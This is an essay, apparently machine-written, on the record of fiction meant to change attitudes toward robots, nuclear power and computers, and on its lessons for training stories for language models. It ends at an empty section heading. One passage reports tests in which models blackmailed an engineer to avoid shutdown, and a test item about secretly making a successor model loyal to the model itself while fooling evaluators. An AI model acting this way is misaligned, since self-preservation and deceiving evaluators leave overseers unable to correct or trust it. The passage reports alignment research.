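# Fiction written to change attitudes toward technology: the historical record and its bearing on fiction for AI training data

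## What counts as persuasive fiction, and what would show that it worked

Persuasive fiction about technology is fiction written or paid for with a stated or documented aim of changing people's attitudes to a technology. An attitude is a person's favourable or unfavourable evaluation of something, and researchers usually measure it with survey questions. Authors, government agencies and companies have produced such fiction since the 1930s, much of it about robots, nuclear power and computers. Isaac Asimov wrote robot stories to counter what he called the Frankenstein complex, the fear that created beings will turn on their makers. Walt Disney's studio made *Our Friend the Atom*, a television film that presents nuclear energy as a genie who grants wishes.

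Since 2025 some people have written stories of this kind for machines to learn from. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns from an enormous body of text, which includes plenty of fiction about treacherous robots. Silverbook proposed doubling the amount of online fiction about well-behaved AI in *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, and has since released 5,000 machine-written novels. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained models on stories about AIs behaving admirably. What can we learn about writing such training stories from the long history of fiction meant to change people's minds about machines?

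### The definition and its edges

The definition requires an aim and some record of it, such as a letter, an interview, a contract or a grant application. Influence alone is not enough. *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, which the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, produced with a Cambridge research centre after workshops in 2017 and 2018, credits the *Terminator* films with shaping the public's view of AI since 1984. It gives mostly commercial reasons: studios finance films that resemble earlier successes, and news editors under time pressure choose familiar images. Even a film with that much influence falls outside the definition if nobody made it to change what people think of a technology.

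The closest concept in the scholarly literature is entertainment-education. *The Status of Entertainment-Education Worldwide* (Singhal and Rogers, 2004) defines it as designing a media message to both entertain and educate, in order to increase knowledge, create favourable attitudes, shift social norms and change behaviour. It counts more than 200 such projects since the mid-1980s, most of them radio and television soap operas about health in Latin America, Africa and Asia. Persuasive fiction about technology has a narrower subject, but it also includes work by novelists who have no research staff and no plan to measure its effects. The two categories overlap in *The Lawsons*, a radio serial that the Australian Broadcasting Corporation launched in 1944 to spread new farming methods among farm families.

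The evidence for a work's aim depends on who started it. Often the only evidence of an author's aim is what the author said about it, sometimes decades later and after the books had become famous. A government agency leaves budgets and memoranda from the time. A company leaves similar papers, but it usually also has a product to sell, so it is hard to tell whether a work changed attitudes to computers in general or just helped sell one firm's computers. "Sponsor" covers any agency, company or campaign that commissioned, funded or vetted a work, and a work can have several. The Indian detective series *Jasoos Vijay*, made to raise awareness of HIV, came from India's AIDS control organisation, its national broadcaster and a BBC charity, with British government money.

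Some cases are borderline. An educational film may spend most of its running time on physics and only frame the lesson with a fairy tale. In the late 1980s the Harvard Alcohol Project got the idea of the designated driver into episodes of 75 American television programmes, but the persuasion amounted to a few lines in stories that other people had written for other reasons. The Royal Society describes an advertisement in which a mother sets up Amazon's voice assistant Alexa to coach the father before she leaves him alone with their child. The advertisement is a persuasive story, but it mainly promotes a purchase. A workable rule is to include a case only when it persuades through the story itself, rather than using the story as decoration, though people applying that rule will still disagree about particular films.

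### Four audiences

Most persuasive fiction addresses the general public. The Royal Society reasons that most people know little about the technology itself, so they form expectations from the applications they have used and the stories in circulation. *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018), a survey of how researchers in human-computer interaction cite science fiction, quotes an interview study that fits this reasoning. When asked what "AI" brought to mind, most participants described watching science fiction films.

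Other writers are a second audience that is easy to overlook. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", ends with the robots destroying their masters, and writers have retold that plot ever since. An author who made a different plot respectable could reach millions of people who never read the original book. Film studios might help, since one unconventional hit gives them a new model to copy.

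Engineers and scientists read fiction too, and they decide what gets built. *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature* includes passages in which researchers introduce devices for insertion under the skin by referring to *Doctor Who*'s Cybermen and *The Terminator*. Such citations are weak evidence of influence because they show that researchers know these works and find them useful for opening a paper, but not whether the works led anyone to build anything.

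The fourth audience is people in power. According to the Royal Society, policymakers may respond to a story because it resonates with voters, or the story may influence them directly. A film that influenced them directly could change a law without changing public opinion, so flat polls do not prove that a work failed. Both routes are plausible, but the Royal Society's account rests on workshop discussions among some 150 invited experts, and nobody there measured a story's effect on a minister.

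### A ladder of success

"It worked" can mean at least four things, each harder to establish than the last.

The weakest evidence that a work succeeded is that people saw or heard it. *The Lawsons* turned into a second serial, *Blue Hills*, which ran for about 6,000 episodes over 27 years, so it plainly had listeners. A long run doesn't show that any farmer thought better of a new method because of the serial, and communication scholars took no part in designing or evaluating those early serials. Sponsors like this kind of evidence because audience figures are large and easy to collect.

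The next rung is a change in attitudes, which can be shown only if someone asked the same question before and after. The rung above that is a lasting change, which requires asking again months or years later. The top rung is a change in behaviour or policy, such as when people buy the product, accept the power station or vote differently, or when a legislature acts.

Far more people watched *Jasoos Vijay* than reported changing their behaviour. Singhal and Rogers report 125 million regular viewers. A study in the northern Indian states that the campaign targeted estimated an audience of 36 million there, of whom 5.6 million, or 16%, reported a positive change in their sexual behaviour four months after broadcasts began. That figure rests on viewers' own reports of their private conduct, on a subject where they knew the approved answer, and the study gives no comparison with people who had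 not watched. Singhal and Rogers also credit the South African series *Soul City* with speeding up legislation on domestic violence, but its producers campaigned for the law by other means too, so the drama's own contribution is unknown.

A work can also move some people in the opposite direction from the one intended. The American comedy *All in the Family* made fun of a bigot called Archie Bunker. In a 1974 study of its audience, the psychologists Vidmar and Rokeach found that highly prejudiced people were more likely than others to watch it and to see Archie as lovable and honest. Singhal and Rogers call this the Archie Bunker effect and say it has appeared in many later programmes, usually in a very small part of the audience.

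Finally, the ladder measures success by the sponsor's aim, and the sponsor may be mistaken about what would be good. Some participants in the Royal Society's workshops thought that public fear of nuclear power had been partly useful, because it pushed the people running the technology to build safety into their working culture. A film that calmed that fear would have counted as a success on the ladder, but it might have done harm.

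### The counterfactual problem

The counterfactual is what would have happened if the fiction had not been published. No one can observe it, and most disputes about whether a work succeeded are about how to estimate the counterfactual.

In an invented case, a sponsor releases a film in favour of a new technology, and public approval of the technology rises from 40% to 50% that year. The pollsters also ask people whether they have seen the film.

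| | Share of the public | Approved before | Approved after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the film | 40% | 46% | 59% | +13 |
| Never saw it | 60% | 36% | 44% | +8 |
| Everyone | 100% | 40% | 50% | +10 |

Approval rose by 8 points among people who never saw the film, perhaps because prices fell or newspaper coverage became more favorable. If viewers' approval would have risen by the same 8 points anyway, the film added 13 − 8 = 5 points among viewers. Viewers are 40% of the public, so the film added 0.4 × 5 = 2 points to the national figure. A sponsor who has only the bottom row will credit the film with all 10 points of the national rise.

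That assumption could be wrong in either direction. The viewers in the table were already 10 points more favourable before the film came out, which is to be expected when people choose what to watch. People who seek out a film about a technology may also have been warming to the technology faster than everyone else, in which case the film's true effect is smaller than 5 points.

Subtracting the change among non-viewers can also understate a film's effect, because part of that change can come from hearing about the film. The makers of *Apwe Plezi*, a radio soap opera about family planning in St Lucia, tested for this kind of indirect exposure by putting a new condom brand, "Catapult", into the story and later asking people whether they knew the name. Among listeners, 28% knew it, as did 13% of people who had never listened.

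A better design surveys a treatment group and a control group before and after the broadcasts, as researchers did in a field experiment on the Hindi radio serial *Tinka Tinka Sukh*. In a laboratory, experimenters can also randomly assign who gets the story, which removes the problem of self-chosen audiences. Nobody ran either kind of study for most of the famous works about technology, and it is too late to do so now.

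### How a language model is trained

A language model is a large network of simple computing units. The strengths of the connections between the units are called weights, and training adjusts them. Before training, developers gather text, much of it from the internet, remove duplicates and filter out material they consider harmful. The text that remains is called the training data, or training corpus. A story that someone posts online in the hope of reaching a future model has to get through this filtering to be included.

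Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the actual continuation more likely next time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not yet behave consistently as an assistant.

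Midtraining is a smaller stage of the same kind of training on more carefully selected text. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training. Such a phase is typically shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training, with a larger share of specialised material such as code and mathematics.

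Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example conversations, then reward the answers they want and penalise the ones they do not, often using human ratings.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models, small by commercial standards, on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining. Post-training used about 4 billion tokens of conversations, then 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Developers can add stories at any of these stages. They can also use synthetic document fine-tuning, which is further training on machine-written documents that resemble pretraining text, such as articles or stories. Kutasov and colleagues used this method for their fiction about well-behaved AI.

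Such stories are meant to reduce misalignment, which is behaviour by an AI system that goes against what its developers or users intend. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several companies were placed in invented workplace dilemmas and sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Tice and colleagues used a milder test of 4,174 questions, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals while appearing obedient to evaluators. Picking an option from a list is closer to answering a survey question than to acting, so the gap between people's attitudes and their behaviour has a rough counterpart in the gap between a model's answers and its actions.

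Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that text describing AI as treacherous makes the models trained on it more treacherous. Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who studies the idea, called it "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, though he thought the mechanism was probably real. Tice and colleagues have since tested it directly by comparing four versions of one model: one trained on ordinary web text, one on web text with most mentions of AI removed, and two on ordinary web text plus about 1% machine-written documents, which showed AIs behaving badly for one version and well for the other. They kept the rest of the training as constant as they could, so differences in behaviour point to the text about AI. Historians can't make the same comparison for the Disney film, because they can't observe the 1950s without it.

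### The kinds of evidence

The evidence on people begins with testimony, in which writers recall what they were trying to do and engineers recall what they read. Testimony can establish a writer's aim and occasionally link one book to one career, but nobody collects the recollections of readers whom a story did not affect. Sponsors' records, the next kind of evidence, were made at the time and are good sources on intentions, spending and audience size, though audience size is only the lowest level of success. Opinion polls track attitudes over decades, but usually don't separate people who saw a given work from those who did not. Surveys before and after a single broadcast come closer to measuring the effect of one work. Controlled experiments with readers and viewers can properly estimate what would have happened without the story, though they often use short texts and short follow-ups.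 The last kind of evidence is training experiments on language models, in which researchers change the text and compare how the resulting models behave.

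## Robot stories and the testimony of writers and engineers

Isaac Asimov published his first robot story in 1940, and over the next four decades he explained several times what he had been trying to do. Engineers who read the stories when young have described what they took from them. Most of the evidence that robot fiction changed anyone's mind comes from these recollections.

### What Asimov set out to do

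In *The Rest of the Robots*, Asimov (1964) recalled that the science fiction magazines he read as a teenager kept printing stories with the same plot, in which a robot destroys its maker. He traced the plot to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), whose scientist makes a living creature that ruins him, and to Čapek's *R.U.R.* He thought the First World War had revived it, because scientists had supplied the poison gas. The repetition bored him, and he also disliked the moral. He saw the stories as versions of the legend of Faust, the scholar who trades his soul to the devil for knowledge, and he did not accept that the danger of knowledge was a reason to have less of it.

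Asimov instead reasoned from ordinary engineering. Knives have hilts, stairs have banisters and pressure cookers have safety valves, so people who build robots will presumably build in safeguards. The safeguards might not be perfect, but none of his robots would "turn stupidly on his creator" just to show that its inventor had sinned. Some of his human characters refuse to believe this, and he called their fear the "Frankenstein complex".

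Asimov's descriptions of his purpose varied. In 1981 he said his stories had "self-consciously combated" the Frankenstein complex, in a passage quoted in Aberystwyth University's account of technophobia. In 1982, in the introduction to *The Complete Robot*, he wrote that all he had wanted was a few hundred dollars towards his college tuition and the pleasure of seeing his name in print. His accounts of how the idea arose also differ. In the 1964 version, he has a theory of safe robots first and in 1940 starts writing stories to fit it. In the 1982 version, he sits down on 10 June 1939 to write a sad tale about a lovable robot, and along the way gets the idea of robots as industrial products with safety features.

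These accounts may all be partly true, since a student can both need money and hold opinions about science. But they all date from long after the robot stories had made Asimov famous, so the stories are better evidence of what he was arguing at the time. In "Robot AL-76 Goes Astray", which appeared in February 1942, a robot meant for work on the Moon gets lost on Earth. It only wants to get back to its job, but people shout and run when they see it, and one man shoots at it. Asimov is making an argument about the fear of robots, which is enough for the stories to meet the definition of persuasive fiction. It is probably impossible to establish now how much persuasion mattered to him compared with the tuition money.

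### How the plots worked

"Robbie", the first of the stories, is about a robot nursemaid that cannot speak. The mother of the girl it looks after finds the attachment unnatural, and the parents send the robot away, but nothing they try makes the girl forget it. When the two meet again, Robbie snatches her out of the path of a tractor, and the parents give in. Reason's *Hi, Robot* reads the story as a parable about absurd prejudice against technology, and it is hard to read it otherwise, because the rescue proves that the mother was wrong to distrust the robot.

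In the earliest stories Asimov simply took it for granted that robots had some safeguard. He then spelled it out as the Three Laws of Robotics:

1. A robot must not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by failing to act.
2. A robot must obey human orders, except where an order conflicts with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, as long as doing so conflicts with neither of the other two Laws.

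Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, credits the Laws jointly to Asimov and John W. Campbell, who edited the magazine *Astounding Science-Fiction*. Brown (2012) says in *Asimov's Robots Live On Twenty Years After His Death* that Campbell wrote down the rules that Asimov's robots were already obeying.

All three Laws first appeared together in *Runaround* (Asimov, 1942), a story about a robot that gets stuck between two of them. Two engineers, Powell and Donovan, are sent to reopen an abandoned mining station on Mercury. They need selenium to repair the equipment that keeps them alive in the heat, so Donovan sends a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a nearby pool. Speedy doesn't come back. Something near the pool could destroy a robot, and because Speedy was expensive, its manufacturer had strengthened the Third Law, which requires self-protection. Donovan had also given the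 order casually, which weakened the effect of the Second Law, which requires obedience. Speedy backs away when it gets close to the pool and turns round again when the danger is far enough away for the order to outweigh self-protection. It ends up running in circles at the distance where the two balance, talking nonsense as if drunk. Powell finally walks out into the deadly heat, and Speedy breaks out of the circle to save him because the First Law, which protects humans, outranks the other two.

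Nobody in the story is wicked, and Speedy malfunctions without rebelling or threatening anyone. The suspense comes from two men trying to diagnose the fault before it kills them.

### Adam Link and the question of credit

The sympathetic robot predates Asimov's robot stories. Eando Binder, the pen name of the brothers Earl and Otto Binder, published "I, Robot" in *Amazing Stories* for January 1939, some months before Asimov started "Robbie". Its hero, Adam Link, is a gentle robot whose inventor dies in an accident. People assume the robot murdered him and hunt it. The roboticist Robin Murphy recounts in Robohub's *The original “I, Robot” had a Frankenstein complex* (2022) that Adam then finds a copy of *Frankenstein* and realises why everyone treats robots so badly. So Binder had already blamed Shelley's story for prejudice against robots, and Murphy thinks Asimov coined "Frankenstein complex"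 in response.

In 1982 Asimov acknowledged the debt, naming Binder's story and Lester del Rey's "Helen O'Loy" (1938), about a robot who makes a devoted wife, as the two that had particularly impressed him. Campbell rejected "Robbie" in 1939 because it was too much like "Helen O'Loy", so lovable robots were already familiar by then.

Adam Link is good because he has a conscience. Asimov instead credited his robots' good behaviour to the engineers who made them, and in a 1980 essay that Brown quotes, he wrote that they were "sympathetic because they couldn't help it". This made the friendly robot a claim about technology in general rather than a lucky exception. *Astounding* alone printed eight of his robot stories between 1941 and 1950, and Clarke argues that although others had imagined safe robots first, most of the ideas became attached to Asimov's name because he persisted.

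*The Artificial Alien* (Klass, 1983), a survey by an anthropologist at Barnard College, gives some reason to think that robot fiction would still have changed without him, though less. Klass found that science fiction writers and readers of the 1930s and 1940s had little fear of technology and widely believed that scientists would solve the world's problems. In the same years, Clifford Simak was publishing stories about a robot butler who serves humanity for thousands of years. Campbell also matters because he chose what *Astounding* printed. An editor who liked well-engineered machines could have changed the contents of the leading magazine with the help of several different authors.

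### Robots in later fiction

Asimov was sure that the genre had changed and that he had changed it. In 1964 he wrote that murderous robots of the old type had become rare in the better science fiction magazines, because other writers took the Three Laws for granted and expected readers to do the same. By 1982 he was saying that the whole character of robot stories had changed in "serious printed science fiction". A little independent evidence supports this. Clarke notes that within two years Lester del Rey, by then an established writer, was referring to a robot's built-in and unquestioning obedience.

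Authors are poor judges of their own influence, and Asimov's wording makes the claim hard to test. If editors regard the menace plot as a sign of bad science fiction, "better" magazines will contain few menacing robots regardless of what Asimov wrote. A fair test would have readers who did not know the dates classify a random sample of robot stories, good and bad, from before and after 1940.

Klass did not do this, but was at least an outside reader. The survey follows the robot from the flesh-and-blood rebels of *R.U.R.* to the metal servants of mid-century, whom people in the stories come to like. Because Klass selected the works, the survey can show that robot servants became an established type, but not that menacing robots became rare. Klass also gives a reason for the change that doesn't involve the Three Laws, saying that writers made other aliens a sexual threat but hardly ever robots.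 Klass did not count magazine covers, but thought that robots carried off women on them much less often than tentacled monsters did. Brown, who did not count covers either, says that the robots on the magazines Asimov saw as a boy were usually threatening a scantily clad woman.

Klass also saw the old worry returning. In Robert Heinlein's novel *Friday* (1982), a character remembers the classic stories about the laws of robotics as charming, then asks how anyone could really make an intelligent, self-aware machine loyal to human beings.

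Oliveira and Yadollahi analysed 34 popular films and franchises with social robots in *Robots in movies* (2024) and found that the portrayals tend to be polarised. Asimov had a similar complaint about the stories of 1939, recalling in the introduction to an anthology, *Robots*, that he had tired of robots who were either unrealistically wicked or unrealistically noble. SocietyByte's *Threat, liberation and relationship* (2024) reports on a study that sorted films about AI into threat stories, where the AI is evil, liberation stories, where it is good, and relationship stories, which are more ambivalent. It also reports that another study found films usually portray AI negatively.

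These counts have no equivalent from before 1940, so they cannot measure a trend, but they do show that the menace plot is still common on screen. Reason points out that two of the most anticipated films of 2015, *Avengers: Age of Ultron* and *Terminator Genisys*, were about intelligent machines trying to destroy their creators. Even the 2004 film *I, Robot*, which took its title from Asimov's first collection, has robots rising up against people. Most likely, Asimov helped to change one part of printed science fiction, by an amount nobody has measured, and the change did not carry over to film, where most people now encounter robots.

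### Engineers who credited the stories

The best-known witness is Joseph Engelberger, whose company Unimation built the first industrial robot, the Unimate. General Motors put it on an assembly line in New Jersey in 1961. At 84, Engelberger told Westfair Online that he had read everything Asimov wrote. Asimov had speculated that such a thing could be done, he said, and "I said, 'Why don't I go ahead and build it?'" This first-hand account fits what he had been saying for decades. According to a 1982 *New York Times* report, reproduced in Afflictor's *Isaac Is More Than Just A Whimsical Tribute To Mr. Asimov* (2016), the stories caught his imagination when he was a physics student at Columbia University, and he was naming a new robot Isaac.

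Some details of the story have changed in the retelling. Clarke quotes a source saying that Engelberger read *I, Robot* as a teenager, but the book came out in 1950, when he was about 25. He could have read the stories earlier in magazines. A bigger problem with the story is that Engelberger did not invent the machine. In Electronic Design's *Joseph Engelberger* (2008), he recalled meeting the engineer George Devol at a cocktail party. Over lunch, Devol told him about a patent he had just obtained for a programmable manipulator, and Engelberger replied, "Gee, that sounds like a robot." The New York Review of Books likewise says that Devol had the basic idea before the two men met in 1956.

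Devol already had the factory robot on paper before Engelberger, an admirer of Asimov, heard of it. The stories may have helped Engelberger see what the patent could become and decide to devote his career to it, which would still be a large effect for a few magazine stories. They may also have influenced Devol. RobotShop's *In 1961, the First Robot Arm Punched In*, a repost from the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, describes the pair bonding at the party over science fiction and Asimov. But another businessman might have licensed the same patent simply because factories wanted cheaper labour. The story of the inspired engineer also suited both Engelberger and Asimov. Asimov wrote a foreword for Engelberger's 1980 book on industrial robots, and used Engelberger's career to argue that his own stories had helped to change the world.

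Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, gave more ambiguous testimony. In 1992 he said that after Asimov's "Runaround" appeared, he never stopped thinking about how minds might work. He would have been about fourteen when he read it. He gave Asimov a smaller role in *Why I prefer science fiction to general literature*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in 2011. There he said that he had already read his way through H. G. Wells and Aldous Huxley, and that Asimov and Heinlein renewed an interest he already had. He praised science fiction for its supply of big new ideas, and didn't mention having feared robots or having stopped fearing them.

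Minsky's own fiction also suggests that he took from Asimov a set of interesting problems rather than a feeling of reassurance. He wrote *The Turing Option* (Harrison and Minsky, 1992) with the novelist Harry Harrison, who had suggested that a novel would bring Minsky's theories to a larger audience. The book is about a young genius who builds the first AI with a humanlike mind. In unpublished chapters, the two writers took up the problems that Asimov had explored and borrowed his word "robopsychology".

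The recollections of two eminent men cannot show how often this happened, because interviewers seldom seek out engineers who never read science fiction magazines or devoted readers who took up other careers. A finding that 70% of the roboticists of Engelberger's generation had read Asimov would be weak evidence of his influence if the same were true of physics students who went into other work. Bright teenagers who liked machines were the natural audience for these magazines, so many future engineers would have read them even if the stories had no effect on anyone's career. Engelberger's debt to Asimov seems real, but his testimony does not show whether the friendliness of the robots had anything to do with it.

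### The public's fear

There is almost no evidence from the time that these stories made ordinary people fear robots less. Asimov inferred the fear largely from the popularity of the Frankenstein plot, but readers can enjoy a frightening story without being afraid of the thing in it. Robohub describes the existence of a Frankenstein complex as endlessly debated. In 2013, researchers published a questionnaire to measure it, more than seventy years too late to record how people felt before the stories appeared.

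Later impressions do not suggest that the fear went away. In 2008 the roboticist Bill Smart, quoted by Reason, said people often make nervous jokes about robots taking over the world. Most of these people, he said, had never seen a robot and knew about robots only from films and books. Exposure to fictional robots may still help some people. Green's *Movies May Ease Fear of Robots, Study Finds* describes a survey of 379 older adults that linked familiarity with film robots to less anxiety. However, the survey does not show that Asimov changed public opinion.

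Asimov's early reach was also limited. The stories first appeared in specialist magazines, and *I, Robot* went out of print for a time before a larger publisher, Doubleday, reissued it in 1963. Later sales were better, and the British paperback of *The Rest of the Robots* was reprinted seven times between 1969 and 1976. Sales figures like these are the weakest kind of evidence that fiction changed attitudes.

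The stories also addressed the fear of physical harm more than the fear of losing work. Klass argues that the danger in *R.U.R.* was mainly economic, because robots able to do any job could make human workers unnecessary. The Three Laws stop a robot from injuring a worker but not from replacing one. Asimov (1950) dealt with that worry briefly in *I, Robot*, where the robot psychologist Susan Calvin dismisses labour unions' opposition as ridiculous. This would have done little to reassure a reader who was afraid of losing a job to a machine.

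### Stories about rules that go wrong

Asimov wanted to show that engineers could make robots safe, but a story about a robot that safely does its job has no plot, so he made the safeguards misfire. He admitted in 1964 that, to his great relief, his Laws of Robotics had just enough ambiguity to keep supplying him with conflicts. Anyone who writes fiction about trustworthy machines faces the same problem, because the audience also learns from whatever goes wrong in the story.

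Many of the misfires are more disturbing than Speedy's. In "Liar!", a mind-reading robot decides that disappointing people would harm them, so it tells them whatever they want to hear, with miserable results. Clarke, who treated the stories as tests of a design, found that the definition of "human" was another weak point, because whoever controls it controls whom the robot protects. In one late story, two robots consider which humans are most fit to give them orders, and each concludes that the other robot is the best candidate.

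Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from Asimov's robot stories. A short University of Michigan guide to his books says that he set out to change the image of the robot and succeeded, and that the only evil in the stories comes from humans who misuse the robots or pervert the Laws. Brown says that the stories show how easily the Laws could fail. He also quotes Michael Anissimov, who worked at an institute for AI safety and argued that any set of rules will have conflicts and grey areas. In 2009, Murphy and a colleague, David Woods, proposed replacement laws that put the duty to meet safety and ethical standards on the people who deploy a robot. None of these readers misread Asimov, unlike the viewers who admired Archie Bunker and missed the point of the satire. Asimov put both lessons in the stories, and he could not control which one people remembered by writing reassuring introductions.

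## Sponsors' records of the campaign for the peaceful atom

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers put some of their uranium and other bomb material into an international pool for peaceful uses. "Atoms for Peace" soon became the name of both the proposal and a publicity effort that involved newspapers, publishers, a submarine manufacturer and Walt Disney. Participants left letters, memoranda and advertisements from the time, so historians don't have to rely on recollections from decades later, as they often must with Asimov.

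### The speech and its publicists

Eisenhower, at least, saw the proposal as more than a slogan. In a 1955 letter in the Eisenhower Foundation's online library, his former adviser C. D. Jackson traced the idea of the pool to a memorandum Eisenhower had sent to Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, in August 1953. But officials were also thinking about audiences. A plan in the State Department's published records, written after the speech, proposes a second speech "primarily for the American audience". The department and the US Information Agency, which handled government publicity overseas, would then distribute translations abroad.

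The historian Jacob Darwin Hamblin takes a harsher view in *The Disneyfication of Atomic Power*, an extract in Nautilus from his book *The Wretched Atom* (2021). He argues that the administration conceived the proposal as psychological warfare and launched it without a genuine peaceful programme in place. The administration could count on friendly journalists such as William Laurence of *The New York Times*, whom both the newspaper and the government had earlier paid to report on the atomic bomb. Within weeks of the speech, Laurence described 1953 as the year atomic energy began to move from war to peace.

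The most eager company was General Dynamics. Its old submarine business, Electric Boat, had a reputation as a "merchant of death", and its head, John Jay Hopkins, had recently renamed the firm. In January 1954 the company launched the first nuclear-powered submarine, the USS Nautilus, and in a brochure it presented this warship as proof that people could curb the atom's destructive force. Hopkins then hired the Swiss-born designer Erik Nitsche to make six posters for a 1955 conference in Geneva, each with the company's name and "Atoms for Peace" in one of several languages. According to the design museum Cooper Hewitt, Nitsche had to convince a fearful public that atomic energy could benefit society, without revealing the company's secret projects. Hopkins also hoped to sell reactors, so the posters promoted the firm as well as the technology.

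### *Our Friend the Atom*

Disney's contribution first appeared in 1956 as a 165-page book illustrated by 22 of the studio's artists, according to The Marginalian's *Our Friend the Atom* (2013). The television version aired on ABC on 23 January 1957 as an episode of the weekly series *Disneyland*.

The programme begins with a scene from the studio's 1954 film of Jules Verne's *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Sea*. Disney then appears in front of several of Nitsche's posters, holds up Verne's novel and remarks that fiction often becomes fact. He shows a model of Verne's submarine next to one of the USS Nautilus, without mentioning that the real one is a warship. In *Our Friend the Atom*, an essay named after the programme, Foley points out that Verne's submarine ran on electricity made with sodium and mercury. The hint of atomic power came from the 1954 film, so Disney's scriptwriters partly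 created the prophecy he credited to Verne.

The physicist Heinz Haber takes over as narrator and tells a tale from the *Arabian Nights*. A poor fisherman hauls up a sealed vessel and opens it, releasing a genie who, after centuries of confinement, has resolved to kill whoever frees him. The fisherman pretends not to believe that anyone so large could fit inside. When the genie goes back in to prove it, the fisherman puts the stopper back, and the genie has to promise him wishes to get out again. Haber then holds up a piece of uranium ore and explains that scientists are the fisherman and the genie is in the metal's atoms.

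Most of the rest is a history of atomic physics in everyday terms. A table of mousetraps loaded with ping-pong balls illustrates a chain reaction, and a reactor is described as just a big furnace. The three wishes come near the end. The first is for power, because coal and oil are running out, the second is for food and health, and the third is for peace, so that the genie will stay a friend forever.

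The film frightens its viewers before it reassures them. Christopher Fite, who studies the history of science, describes the sequence in *Science, Magic, and the Atom in Tomorrowland*, published by Genealogies of Modernity. The genie first rises with his arms folded from the mushroom cloud in real footage of a bomb test. A few minutes later, he appears above a nuclear reactor and bows to the audience. Disney's plot needed a genie who meant to kill, just as Asimov's plots needed safeguards that went wrong. But the fisherman is out of danger before the wishes begin, while Asimov's engineers keep finding new faults.

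Fite objects that a genie with a will of his own draws attention away from the people who built the bombs and decided how to use them. The studio could also have picked a less comforting tale. It had already animated "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which Mickey Mouse loses control of a spell, for *Fantasia* (1940). Several years before the broadcast, the mathematician Norbert Wiener had drawn the opposite lesson from the fisherman's story, writing that a genie found in a bottle "had better be left there".

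Haber was an odd choice to explain nuclear energy. Hamblin describes him as a former rocket scientist in Nazi Germany who was not a nuclear physicist. Foley writes that Haber left the German air force in 1942 for the institute where Werner Heisenberg was leading reactor research, but Foley could not find out whether Haber worked on the reactor. Haber's lasting interest seems to have been the medical side of flight. He had already presented a Disney programme about space.

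The publicity included magazine features, syndicated news stories and a scheme that asked businesses to buy prints of the film for schools. The scheme's brochure warned that the country was critically short of scientists and engineers, so recruitment was a second aim, besides calming people's fears. All of the publicity also advertised Tomorrowland, the part of the new Disneyland park devoted to the future. On air, Disney held up sketches for an atomic exhibit there with General Dynamics' name on them. Foley found no sign in biographies of Disney or histories of the park that anyone built the exhibit. In 1959, visitors instead got a ride in eight diesel-driven "atomic" submarines, designed with advice from General Dynamics.

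### Who asked for the film

On 20 December 1955, Abbott Washburn, the acting director of the US Information Agency, wrote to Eisenhower reporting "favorable preliminary conferences" with Disney about an Atoms for Peace cartoon. He noted that Disney's overseas audience was larger than anyone else's. *Disney's Atomic Fleet*, an article by the film historian Mark Langer for Animation World Network, quotes the letter but doesn't say that the administration asked Disney to take part in Atoms for Peace. That common story appears in *Part 3* (2003), a blogger's history of a General Dynamics comic, which dates the request to 1955 and uses Langer as its source.

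The letter is good evidence that the agency talked to Disney and liked how the talks were going. It does not show who approached whom, and it does not mention money. Langer takes the cartoon to be *Our Friend the Atom*, which is plausible, but Washburn did not name it.

The other document comes from the FBI. In early 1957 the bureau wanted an hour of the *Disneyland* series for the 25th anniversary of its crime laboratory. According to MousePlanet, which quotes the bureau's papers, the Disney producer Bill Walsh said there was not enough time, because *Our Friend the Atom* had taken more than a year and a half to produce. He added that such films usually made no profit, and that Disney liked to make one occasionally "as a public service".

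That phrase is the closest thing to a statement of motive from the studio, though it came from Walsh, not Disney. Walsh was also turning down a request for a similar film, which gave him a reason to stress how slow and unprofitable such films were. A film that loses money by itself can still bring the studio a profit if it draws enough visitors to a theme park.

Walsh's remark about timing is more useful, because it implies that work began no later than July 1955, a year and a half before the broadcast. Foley independently supports this date. On 17 July 1955, during the live broadcast of Disneyland's opening day, Haber demonstrated a chain reaction with mousetraps and ping-pong balls, which he repeated in the film. So the project was probably under way five months before Washburn called his agency's talks with Disney "preliminary". Either the agency was interested in a film that Disney had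 already started, or it was discussing a different cartoon, perhaps one for its foreign audiences.

Neither Langer nor Hamblin cites a contract, a payment or a list of changes for *Our Friend the Atom*, though Disney received government money and requests for changes on other productions. In 1942, after meeting officials in Washington, Disney made *The New Spirit*, a cartoon urging Americans to pay their taxes, and government films brought in more than two and a half million dollars in the first year of the war. When the FBI finally agreed to appear on *The Mickey Mouse Club* in 1957, it sent the studio a list of 22 changes and insisted on seeing the finished episodes before broadcast.

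The Eisenhower Foundation's *Book, Our Friend the Atom* describes the book as part of the publicity campaign that followed the speech. The entry looks official but adds very little, because much of it matches The Marginalian's blog post word for word.

On this evidence, Disney most likely started the film himself, to provide a subject for his television series and attract visitors to his park. He had help from General Dynamics and, according to Langer, from the US Navy. Officials were glad to have a film that fitted their policy so well, and they may have encouraged it, but the documents do not show that the government commissioned it.

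### Comics and cartoons

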